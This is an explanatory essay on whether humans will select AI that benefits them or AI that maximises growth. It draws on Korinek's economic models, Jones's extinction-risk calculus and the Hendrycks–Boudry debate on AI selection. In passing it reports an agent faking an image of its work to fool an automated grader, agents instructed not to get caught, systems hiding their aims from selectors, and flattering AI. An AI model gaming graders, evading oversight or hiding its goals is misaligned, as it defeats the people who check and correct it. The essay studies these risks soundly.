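# Whether humans will select AI systems that benefit them or AI systems that maximise growth

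## The claim and the premises it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do nearly all the work that now earns people a wage. There are two views about which AI systems would then multiply and which would die out. On one view, people will buy, fund and permit the systems that are good for them, so the economy will keep serving human welfare. On the other, competition will favour whatever grows fastest, whether or not people benefit. Vasco Grilo and Remmelt Ellen set out these views in a few lines each on 21 and 22 October 2024, in a comment thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

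The thread was in the comments on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a post by Remmelt Ellen, an organiser with the protest group Stop AI, explaining the group's plan for a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's office. Grilo and Ellen disagreed about the longer run but agreed on two near-term forecasts. Grilo put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years below one in a million, and Ellen agreed with that figure for extinction caused by AI. Grilo also offered to bet against US unemployment reaching tens of per cent within a few years, and Ellen said he would bet the same way.

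Ellen asked whether Grilo had looked at the pace of automation behind the steady unemployment figures. Grilo had not, but he thought economic growth was a reasonable proxy. The world economy took roughly 230,000 years to double in hunter-gatherer times and takes about 20 years now. He inferred that automation had sped up enormously, yet world unemployment was only 5.3% in 2022. He could see AI performing the vast majority of economically valuable tasks over "decades to centuries", but thought people would allow this only if they benefited. As a first approximation, he assumed that humans would be "selecting AIs which benefit them, not AIs which maximally increase economic growth".

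Ellen answered that AI corporations increasingly make the decisions for us. In Ellen's account, a corporation makes and markets products to raise its profit, partly by replacing expensive staff with machines that do good-enough work. It has to promise buyers some benefit, but it can also sell by hiding the harm, as tobacco and oil companies did. Grilo accepted, as a first approximation, that corporations maximise profit, but argued that this would favour AI that benefits people. He reasoned that people ultimately want to be happy and don't want a larger gross world product for its own sake, so they will tend to pay more for AI that serves their welfare, and the companies that build it will earn more than their rivals. He added that growth in the human economy, as distinct from an economy of AIs, has historically been good for people.

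Both men assume that companies pursue profit, but they disagree about what is profitable. They never settled the disagreement. The next morning, Ellen wrote that the subject involved several crucial considerations that would take too long to unpack.

### What full automation means

Grilo's claim is about what economists and AI researchers often call full automation, a condition in which AI and robots can do nearly all paid work at lower cost than people. A robot that can fold a shirt, but only for forty dollars, would not replace a launderer who does it for less. Some human jobs could remain under this definition, because customers might still want a human priest or goalkeeper, and the law might still require a human judge.

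Full automation requires more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), at least on the narrower definitions of that disputed term. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. It notes that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. AGI of that kind could arrive long before machines can cheaply rewire a house.

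Employers now need workers, so people earn wages and have bargaining power because they can walk out. Full automation would take away most of that income and bargaining power. Grilo applied the unemployment record only to the next few years, and it cannot settle the long-run question. It comes from economies in which workers who lost one job could move to tasks that machines did badly, and few such tasks would remain under full automation.

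Machines still fall some way short of human workers, though the gap on computer work has narrowed fast. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI give AI agents 240 real freelance projects, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported that the best agents successfully completed less than 3% of the projects. By 10 November 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3%, according to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The article also notes that the test leaves out manual work, talks with clients and jobs that run for months. At the research institute Epoch AI, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the institute's own tasks and found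 that none met its standard for an employee. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings, with self-driving cars the notable exception.

### Selection and the selectors

Selection is any process through which some AI systems gain more copies, money and use than others because of how they behave. A model that spreads only because its maker happened to own a spare data centre has not been selected in this sense. Selection does not require an AI system to want to reproduce. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, describe the ingredients: families of AI models replicate when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention.

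A selector is any party whose decision makes one AI system spread rather than another. Buyers, investors, developers, voters, states and other AI systems can all be selectors.

An AI homework tutor could come in two kinds, one that makes the child work through the problem and one that gives the answer with a cheerful explanation. The child has to live with whichever is selected but doesn't make the decision. Several other groups do, and their decisions can conflict. Parents select when they pay for a subscription, and they mostly see whether the homework got done without tears. Investors select when they fund the company whose subscriber numbers are growing faster, which pays for the computing power to serve more children. Designers select when they test two versions on users and keep the one that brings children back the next day. A ministry of education selects when it licenses one tutor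 for every school in the country, or bans the other for children under ten.

The large models themselves also face roughly the pressure from buyers on which Grilo relies. At the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it had work to do on making them nice to work with and promised to put that first in coming releases. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most users' verdicts on the larger model were negative. Investors exert a different pressure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* treats strong test scores as the lift that Anthropic wanted before its expected stock-market debut. Governments can interfere with both pressures. US export controls stopped the Remote Labor Index trial of an earlier Anthropic model after 218 of the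 240 projects, as the Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026).

An AI system does a small part of the selecting whenever it grades another system's work and somebody acts on the grade. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes an automated judge that was built to grade freelance projects and tuned on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25%. On one job, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of its 3D design, which a judge can catch only by opening the design file in the right software. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a client who relied on it would probably have hired the best model available but paid for a good deal of work that a careful person would have sent back.

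### The argument in six premises

A human-benefiting AI is one whose use leaves people better off, by their own considered judgement or by measured welfare. A growth-maximising AI raises output, or its own reinvestment and spread, as fast as possible, regardless of how much people benefit. Grilo argues that human-benefiting systems will spread even where growth-maximising ones would expand the economy faster. This argument needs six premises.

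- P1: Human choice decides which AI systems spread. This fails if the decisions pass to AI systems, or if competition leaves the people nominally in charge with only one option they can afford.
- P2: People choose what benefits them. This fails if they cannot tell a helpful system from a harmful one, or if they can tell and take the tempting one anyway.
- P3: Suppliers gain by meeting that demand. It is false wherever a company earns more by concealing harm, trapping its customers or pushing costs onto outsiders.
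- P4: People keep their purchasing power, meaning the income and wealth that make their preferences count in markets, and they go on making the decisions. A collapse in wages would break this premise if only a few people owned the machines.
- P5: Those who pay for benefit keep pace with those who only reinvest. If they fall behind, their choices may stay as wise as ever and steer a shrinking share of the economy.
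- P6: Politics corrects what markets get wrong. This fails if governments stop answering to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer need, or if rivalry between states makes correction too costly.

Grilo comes close to stating P1, P2 and P3. Ellen attacks P1 when he says that corporations make the decisions, and P2 and P3 when he says that corporations can hide the harm. Elsewhere in the thread he argues that machine components would evolve towards conditions of their own that kill people, which would rule out P1 entirely. Neither man discusses P4 or P5 in this exchange, which is a large gap because full automation threatens those premises most directly. People with no income can't influence suppliers through what they buy, even if they know what is good for them.

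The word "allow" in Grilo's comment could also mislead, because humanity would have to act together to allow AI to take over most work, whereas one person can choose alone to pay more for a better product. No body exists to grant such permission. In practice, the permission would consist of millions of separate purchases, hirings, investments and laws. Each might be sensible for the person who made it, but together they might still produce an outcome that most people would have refused if asked. The claim therefore relies heavily on P6, since voting and law-making are the main ways in which people decide such things jointly.

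P3 also involves more than it first appears to, because Grilo's reasoning works most directly when the buyer and the user are the same person. A warehouse operator who buys an AI system to run the shelves wants speed and low cost, and shoppers' happiness affects the decision only through what they later spend. In an ordinary market that link is often strong enough, because an operator with slow deliveries loses customers. The link weakens with each additional business between the AI system and a human consumer, and it disappears if the final customer is another machine.

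Losing some premises would damage the claim more than losing others. If P6 holds, governments can repair many failures of P2 and P3 by banning the harmful product or making its seller pay for the damage. They can also make up for a failure of P4 by taxing the owners of the machines and paying everyone an income. But P6 depends on people keeping some influence over their governments, so it is a poor backup if P1 and P4 both fail.

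### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that humans will select beneficial AI may mean different things. The weakest version is that some of the AI systems that spread will still benefit people. A stronger version is that when benefiting people conflicts with growth, the systems that benefit people will prevail. The strongest is that nearly everyone will benefit.

The weakest version of the claim is easy to believe but offers little reassurance. It could be true in a world where AI systems cured a few diseases but covered most farmland with power stations for their own use. Lo and Zhao make a related distinction in their mathematical model of humans and AI evolving side by side. They ask separately whether helpful behaviour emerges, whether it persists and whether there is enough of it. Under certain conditions in their model, selection maintains some helpful behaviour, but the human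 population still declines.

Grilo asserts the middle version of the claim when he writes "not AIs which maximally increase economic growth". This version needs P1 to P5 to hold reasonably well, with P6 covering the lapses. They would have to hold for the decades or centuries he has in mind, so a few years of satisfied customers would not establish the claim.

The middle version does not imply the strongest one either. Markets respond to money, so an economy could devote all its machines to human welfare and still serve only, say, the ten thousand families that owned them. Grilo writes of "humans" without saying which. For the benefit to reach nearly everyone, P4 must be true of people who own no shares in the machines and can no longer sell their work. Their income would have to come from ownership that somebody gave them or from a government that kept paying them.

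## Where growth and human benefit coincide and where they part

Grilo's contrast between AI that benefits people and AI that maximises growth matters only where the two differ. Growth and human benefit have mostly gone together in the past. People in countries that grew rich eat better, live longer and lose fewer children than their great-grandparents did. Full automation could change this, because growth has benefited people mainly through wages, which an automated economy might not need to pay.

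### Output, surplus and welfare

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Goods that firms use up in making something else are not final, so GDP includes a loaf of bread but does not count the baker's flour a second time. Economic growth is the rise in GDP after adjusting for changes in prices.

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what she does pay. A woman who would pay up to $50 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 has a surplus of $30, while GDP includes only the $20. If the company starts giving the chatbot away, her surplus rises to $50 and her $20 drops out of GDP. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis estimate consumer surplus by asking people whether they would give up a digital service for a month for a stated sum. The method suits generative AI because many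 people use chatbots without paying. However, it would also put a high value on an app that someone wants to stop using but can't.

There are two common accounts of welfare, or how well people's lives go. On the preference account, which most economics uses, a person is better off when she gets more of what she prefers. On the other, well-being consists of things like health, happiness or friendship, and people can prefer things that damage it. A man who gambles away his rent, for example, satisfies a preference with each bet but may damage his well-being. Consumer surplus measures only preferences backed by money, so it would not show whether people were choosing AI that is bad for them on the second account.

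A capable AI system could also change what people want. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, calls one form of this a manipulation externality. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a sale, such as smoke from a factory. Economists can usually value the smoke by asking the neighbours what they would pay to be rid of it. If an AI companion has reshaped a user's wishes, her answer to a similar question partly reflects the companion's influence. Perrier sets out conditions under which markets, combined with redistribution, can deliver an efficient outcome that a society has chosen. They include a stable rule for whose preferences count, and which ones, and the absence of this kind of manipulation.

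### Why growth has usually reached people

In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a welfare measure from consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. They ask how far consumption in the United States would have to fall before a random person's life there was no better than a random person's life in another country, such as France. Across countries, their measure is closely correlated with GDP per person, but the two differ widely for some countries. Western Europe is much closer to the United States in welfare than in GDP per person because its people live longer, work less and have more equal incomes.

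Growth and human benefit have matched closely because firms that wanted to produce more had to hire people, whose wages then bought much of what the firms produced. Governments taxed both the firms and their workers, and paid for sewers, vaccines and schools. Each of these links could weaken without any fall in GDP.

The most familiar way growth and welfare diverge is through distribution. *The Economic Engine*, a section of an online AI safety textbook, notes that GDP leaves out unpaid work, overvalues harmful production and treats what people can afford to pay for something as its value to society. It adds that extra resources benefit people less the more they already have. Suppose, as economists often do, that each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare. Raising a poor family's income from $10,000 to $20,000 then adds as much to welfare as raising a rich family's from $1 million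 to $2 million, but the rich family's gain adds a hundred times as much to national income.

### An economy of machines for machines

When growth goes only to a few rich people, some humans still benefit. In a machine economy, AI systems produce for other AI systems, and the output may never reach any human. Hadfield and Koh (2025) think AI agents that can carry out long, complex tasks with little human oversight may be working across the economy within the coming decade. The economist Anton Korinek has worked out what could happen if such agents also took a large share of the resources.

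Economists usually treat people as agents and machines as objects. People consume and supply labour, while machines receive investment and supply capital services. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, describes both in the same terms. Humans and machines are entities that absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves, and they supply work. Food for a family and electricity for a data centre have the same economic function. The number of each kind of entity changes according to a simple rule:

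N′ = G(x) · N

Here N is the number of entities now, N′ is the number in the next period, x is the resources each entity absorbs, and G is a growth function. At the subsistence level of x, G equals one and the number of entities stays constant. The rule does not require a machine to be conscious.

Production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. In the simplest version, from Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, machine work can replace human work completely, and output Y is:

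Y = T^α · (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

T is the land, L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivities, and α is the share of income that goes to landowners.

If people own all the land, they gain from an extra machine only when it produces more than its upkeep. As an invented example, suppose land earns a third of all income and one machine does exactly one person's work. Machines are then worth having once their upkeep falls below two-thirds of a person's upkeep. The machines receive only their upkeep, and Korinek remarks that one could call them property or "emancipated but broke". People collect their own wages and all the rent, so once machine upkeep is below that threshold, the economy can support more people than it could without machines.

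If the machines own all the land instead, they produce only for one another and no people remain. The technology is the same as before, so the difference comes from ownership alone. Every other division of the land falls between these two extremes. Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs human customers, because a machine that sells its work can buy electricity and chips with the proceeds, and that spending is demand like any other.

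Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists several ways machines could gain control of resources. They could start with some wealth and legally accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people. They could also break the law, either by using superior intelligence to extract wealth or by taking it by force. Computer viruses already use resources that nobody agreed to give them.

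If machine productivity keeps rising, the value of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero unless people keep all the property, the scarce things needed to make human goods are of no value to machines, or human labour remains essential for something machines can't do without. Full automation all but rules out the third exception, and the second looks unlikely because people and machines both need land and energy. People would then have to depend on ownership or a guaranteed income. The prediction about human numbers deserves less weight than the result about ownership, because it assumes that population follows resources, an assumption Korinek treats as relevant mainly to poorer countries.

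Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, consider an extreme case in which an AI entity owns all the capital and spends part of the output on its own purposes. Nobody can tax that spending, and it adds nothing to human welfare. People consume only what the government raises by taxing the rest. With no tax, capital grows as fast as it can and people get nothing.

In the simplest version of Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best tax rate for people equals the rate at which they discount the future, usually put at around 4% a year. If the AI's capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed, a 4% tax would slow its growth to about 15%. Korinek and Lockwood note that this case could also describe a world in which a few people own the machines and are already so rich that consuming more hardly matters to them, so it does not require AI systems to rebel.

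### Whether a machine economy counts as growth

Under national accounting rules, an economy can grow without people consuming more. GDP consists of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. An AI system is not a household, so its purchases don't count as consumption, but a new data centre or power station counts as investment whoever uses it. A machine economy that built more of them each year would therefore show growth even if people's lives didn't improve. If it only replaced what wore out, GDP would be positive but flat, and net domestic product, which subtracts wear and tear, would be zero.

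Korinek has split the American national accounts for the second quarter of 2018 between humans and machines. At annual rates, he assigns $13.9 trillion of consumption (68% of GDP) to humans and $3.6 trillion of investment (18%) to machines, and treats $3.5 trillion of government spending as shared. He thinks the machine figure severely understates what intelligent machines absorb, because firms book most of it as an intermediate cost, which GDP leaves out. But the figure also includes new houses, which people live in, and that overstates the machines' share.

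Measuring real growth also requires tracking the prices of a basket of goods, and the basket for humans differs from the one for machines. Producing what humans consume takes more human labour than machine upkeep does, so Korinek expects the machine basket to get cheaper faster. The same economy would then show faster growth when measured with the machine basket than with the human one. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* reports his estimate that the machine side had seen double-digit growth over the previous decade while the human side had almost stagnated. The estimate depends on counting companies such as Google and Facebook as artificial agents, although people own their shares.

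It is correct but misleading to call all this "growth". Economists count a power station as output today because they expect it to eventually serve consumers, and in a pure machine economy it never does. The machines might have welfare of their own. Perrier leaves that open and lets institutions give each agent a welfare weight, which may be zero. But Grilo's claim is about benefit to people, and even a positive weight for machines would not make their output benefit people.

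### How much extinction risk growth is worth

Faster growth could also come with a risk of killing everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk a society should accept. In his first model, running an advanced AI for another year raises everyone's consumption by a rate g but ends humanity with probability δ. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as δ × v is smaller than g, so the best stopping point is where:

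v = g/δ

For the United States today, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is roughly 6. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, from a historical 2%. He considers yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he says are made up for illustration. At 2%, the expected loss is 12% of consumption a year against a gain of 10%, so society should never switch the AI on. At 1%, society should switch it on, then stop using it when v reaches 10.

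How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and express it as a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, without limit. When γ is 2 or more, utility has an upper limit, however rich people become. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to further consumption, and this happens much faster when γ is high.

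If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single gamble at the start and calculates the highest risk worth taking. He also considers an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite, and one that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years.

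| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When utility has a ceiling, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does. Longer life justifies much more, because it directly offsets the risk of death and doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Giving more weight to the future widens this difference. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't change the death rate, but raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate.

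Some people will find even the cautious figures too high. Jones concedes that he treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and that many people instinctively disagree. He also leaves out spending on safety, which he addressed in a later paper listed in his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

Jones's assumption that growth raises everyone's consumption matters more for Grilo's claim. If the growth happened in a machine economy, people would face the same risk of extinction without benefiting, so no level of risk would be worth taking. In practice, no single planner makes the decision either. A company that deploys a dangerous but productive system collects the profit and bears only a small part of the risk. Jones also expects poorer people to accept larger risks than richer people, since extra consumption is worth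 more to them.

### The post-growth objection

Post-growth economists want wealthy countries to stop treating GDP growth as a goal. They argue that output is closely tied to energy and material use, and that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to AI. O'Neill and colleagues think companies that compete for profit and speed in a growth-oriented economy are unlikely to build AI that serves human welfare. They fear that a superintelligent system trained on the idea of endless growth might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

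One proposed alternative to maximising growth is satisficing, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme. Everyone would have enough food, health care and education while total resource use stayed within planetary limits. Caps on energy or computing power would enforce those limits, because efficiency alone tends to make firms produce more.

In part of this argument, O'Neill and colleagues challenge Grilo directly. They write that markets follow ability to pay and respond more to wants, which advertising shapes, than to needs. They also compared 417 occupations by how far machines could take over their tasks. On estimates from 2013, the jobs most open to automation were less satisfying and less meaningful. On estimates from 2023, that pattern weakens or even reverses, with teachers and therapists now exposed. Exposed jobs won't necessarily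 be replaced, but AI could evidently raise output by taking over work that people are glad to do, and GDP would not measure their loss.

The argument is weaker when it moves from the economy to AI systems. Developers train models to predict text and to produce answers that score well, and a company's wish for profit doesn't by itself give its model the goal of growth. O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that an AI told to provide enough for everyone would be safer than one told to maximise GDP, because a catastrophe is harder to imagine. That justifies investigating the idea but is weak support for an economic programme.

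The main reply is that growth pays for welfare. Hospitals, pensions and clean water all cost money. O'Neill and colleagues note that billions of people can't meet their essential needs, and the job guarantee they propose would draw on productivity gains from AI. By Jones's figures, fast innovation may be worth most for the years of life it provides. In Korinek and Lockwood's formal version of the reply, a patient society should tax AI capital lightly so that there is more to share later, but it must tax that capital at some point, or growth will pay for nothing that people use.

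### Two systems and their buyers

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice between growth and welfare could depend on who is buying. A licence for either of two AI systems costs $10 million a year. One system runs a factory that makes cooling pumps for data centres, whose operators pay exactly what the pumps are worth to them. The other looks after 5,000 frail people at home. The law caps the fee for home care at $3,000 a year per patient, though the average patient would pay $9,000. There are no other costs.

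| Per year | Factory system | Care system |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, which count towards GDP | $30m | $15m |
| Value to the customers | $30m | $45m |
| Licence | $10m | $10m |
| Gain to an investor | $20m | $5m |
| Gain to a cooperative of the patients | $20m | $35m |

The factory system adds twice as much to GDP. The care system creates more value after costs, $35 million against $20 million, but most of that goes to the patients, so an investor buys the factory system. If the patients form a cooperative, they pay the fee to themselves and it cancels out, so they buy the care system. A company run by an AI system for its own expansion also buys the factory system, but it spends the $20 million profit on two more factory licences, so no person ever receives it.

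If the patients now lose most of their income and can pay only $1,000 each, together they can raise $5 million, half the price of a licence. Their consumer surplus has collapsed, though the care would relieve the same pain as before. A government could take half of the factory's profit in tax and use it to buy the care licence. The town would then have both systems, as the defenders of growth say it should, for as long as the government was willing and able to collect the tax.

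## Breeding or natural selection

The investor, the patients and the government in this example all decide which system to buy. P1 is the claim that human decisions like these will determine which AI systems spread. The best-known argument against P1, from evolutionary biology, is that if AI systems compete and change from one version to the next, natural selection may shape them more than any person does. Critics of this argument reply that people are breeding AI, much as they bred dogs from wolves, and can choose the traits they want.

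### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, based his argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) on two premises: natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, and it tends to produce selfish behaviour.

For the first premise, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (heredity), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential success). These conditions don't require DNA, and AI development seems to meet all three. Banks and armies want different agents, developers build new models from the code, data and outputs of old ones, and customers drop some products for others. Web browsers already evolve in this loose sense. Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome, and Microsoft's replacement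 for it runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes over one generation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of descendants it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second term accounts for changes in the trait between parent and descendant. Suppose half of all office agents ask before spending money and half don't, and companies make one copy of each agent that asks and three of each agent that doesn't. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero, and the share of agents that spend without asking rises from 50% to 75% in one round.

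In the second premise, "selfish" describes behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Lions that kill a rival's cubs are selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes a person's job often is too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds the example of AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors. Because the definition is so broad, it is easier to show that selfish AI will spread than that it will be dangerous.

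The case for danger depends on what competing organisations would choose. If one company tells its agent not to break the law and a less scrupulous rival tells its agent not to get caught, the rival's agent will usually do better because it has all the same options and a few more. Other companies will then copy it. Managers also stop checking work that has gone well for a year, then give the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. Armies face a harsher version of the same pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who expect certain defeat without autonomous weapons and might rationally accept a 10% chance of losing control of them. People make each of these decisions, but competition leaves them little room to decide otherwise.

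Hendrycks considers whether cooperation, which also evolves, might protect people. Animals help others that can return the favour, relatives that share their genes, and members of groups that do better together. He expects none of these mechanisms to protect people, since AI systems far more capable than people would gain little from trading with them, would resemble one another more than they resembled people, and would work better in groups without them. The trade argument is strongest under full automation, when people have no useful work to offer. Even then, people who owned land or machines would have something to exchange, as in Korinek's model.

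### Cowen's reply

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen asks why Hendrycks offers no formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. Cowen wants any such model to include, among other things, the fact that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days. They already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, for example. Some people may want a ruthless assistant, but Cowen doubts that most do, since they don't look for ruthlessness when they hire human staff.

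His second point is that people can make what economists call principal-agent contracts with AI systems. In these, an employer ties an agent's reward to results. The employer can in theory do as well as if it could watch and direct every step, provided the agent doesn't mind risk. An agent that dislikes risk does somewhat too little work, though often still a fair amount. People would stop investing in an agent that did no work, so selection would remove it.

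The first point is stronger than the second. A contract gives an AI system an incentive only if the system values the reward, the employer can judge the results, and the system can pay for any serious damage it causes. Current systems own nothing, and a system able to fake its results would defeat the contract. Cowen limits both points to an early period and leaves open what pleasing people would lead to over time. He reports that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and objects that a string of verbal arguments cannot support so high a figure. Lo and Zhao's 2026 model is one response to the request for mathematics.

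### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding also meets them, and it has produced many gentle animals. They argue that Hendrycks first uses a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody foresees or chooses the result. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets this difference aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting how AI systems will behave.

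Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He places populations in a "Darwinian space" along dimensions such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly small changes alter their chances of reproducing, and how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Textbook natural selection occupies one region of this space. Slime moulds and growing empires lie further out, as do most computer viruses, which multiply without mutating. Boudry and Friederich add dimensions on which AI development looks unlike textbook selection.

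| | Textbook natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Random mutation and recombination | Designs by engineers who partly foresee the effects |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | From rivals' products and older systems too |
| What decides success | Blind conditions such as predators and food | Developers, customers and regulators with aims of their own |

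Foresight lets an engineer who understands a system skip thousands of failures that blind mutation would have to go through. It also lets a breeder change which traits lead to more offspring by choosing the parents, and Boudry and Friederich consider this effect more important. The Price equation has no term for why one individual leaves more descendants than another. A wolf that rolled over for strangers might starve in the wild, but it would have high fitness (w) if a breeder fed and mated it.

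The usual biological test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. By the same test, AI was fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because developers decided which systems to train, release and retire. They expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or hunger for power, as owners put down dogs that bite.

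A clever system might instead work out how people were selecting and hide its true aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would need selfish aims before it had anything to hide, so this objection assumes the selfishness that Hendrycks set out to explain. For evolution to be the cause, selfishness would have to grow slightly in each generation without developers noticing and acting against it. The reply is sound, but it addresses only one way AI could become dangerous. An AI system might also seek power because power helps with almost any goal, a possibility that Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave out of their paper.

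### Ruthless markets

Competition can produce results that no company intended, even if every company exercises foresight. Boudry and Friederich respond to this worry with two examples of dangerous technologies that became safer in competitive industries. In aviation, passengers want safe flights, airlines investigate accidents and advertise their safety records, and regulators set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that the race for cheap reactors would erode safety.

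Boudry and Friederich name two reasons AI could be harder to manage. First, general-purpose AI could fail or help criminals in countless ways, whereas nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor core might melt. Second, developers understand little of what happens inside their models. Breeders likewise knew nothing of genes for most of history, and potato varieties sometimes turned poisonous as a result. They think such ignorance makes accidents more likely but gives selfish systems no particular advantage.

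Aviation and nuclear power support a narrower conclusion than the general one about markets. A plane crash kills customers immediately and in public, so the airline can't deny it. Tobacco, Ellen's example, kills decades later, which gave the companies time to deny the harm. Households rarely know which reactor produced their electricity, so most of the pressure for nuclear safety must come from regulators and courts. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this dependence when they say that competition need not erode safety as long as customers' preferences, regulation or liability give companies a reason to stay safe. Much of their evidence for P1 is therefore evidence for P6.

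### What breeders want

An army that builds targeting systems and keeps the most lethal ones has domesticated them by Boudry and Friederich's definition. They stress that domesticated does not mean safe, and that fighting breeds such as the American Bully XL sometimes attack even their owners. So P1 could be true and AI could still do great harm, if the people selecting the systems wanted harmful things or considered only one trait.

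Selecting farm animals on a single measure can harm them. Breeders selected meat chickens for fast growth, and the modern bird reaches slaughter weight in about six weeks, often with weak legs and a strained heart. Cows that give very large amounts of milk are prone to lameness and udder infections. Farmers did not want lame animals, but they earn money by the kilogram or litre. Similarly, a developer who keeps whichever model scores best on a test may also get unwanted traits.

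Selecting for output could favour the selfishness that domestication is supposed to prevent. A breeder who keeps the hen that lays the most eggs in a crowded cage may be keeping the one that drives the others from the feed. Similarly, an AI company that keeps the sales agent with the highest revenue could be keeping one that takes sales from the other agents. Boudry and Friederich are right that selectors can penalise aggression, but only if they can measure it.

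Pugs and bulldogs are a different case, because their owners love them. Buyers wanted flat faces and wrinkled skin, and dog shows rewarded both. Many of the dogs now struggle to breathe, and many bulldogs can't give birth without surgery. Buyers can see a puppy's face when they buy it, but they find out about its breathing later. Controlling the dogs' reproduction gave people the look they wanted, but many might not have chosen it if they had known how much they would spend on vet's bills.

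Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, accepts Boudry and Friederich's argument and extends it. The paper argues that organisms compete for food and mates because they must stay alive, while an AI system produces answers for someone else and takes its goals from the user's request. Natural selection gave animals a drive to survive, whereas users and developers keep AI systems that are useful, and training reinforces responses people like. Heylighen concludes that this selects for submissive systems, and warns that their flattery could confirm unhealthy beliefs.

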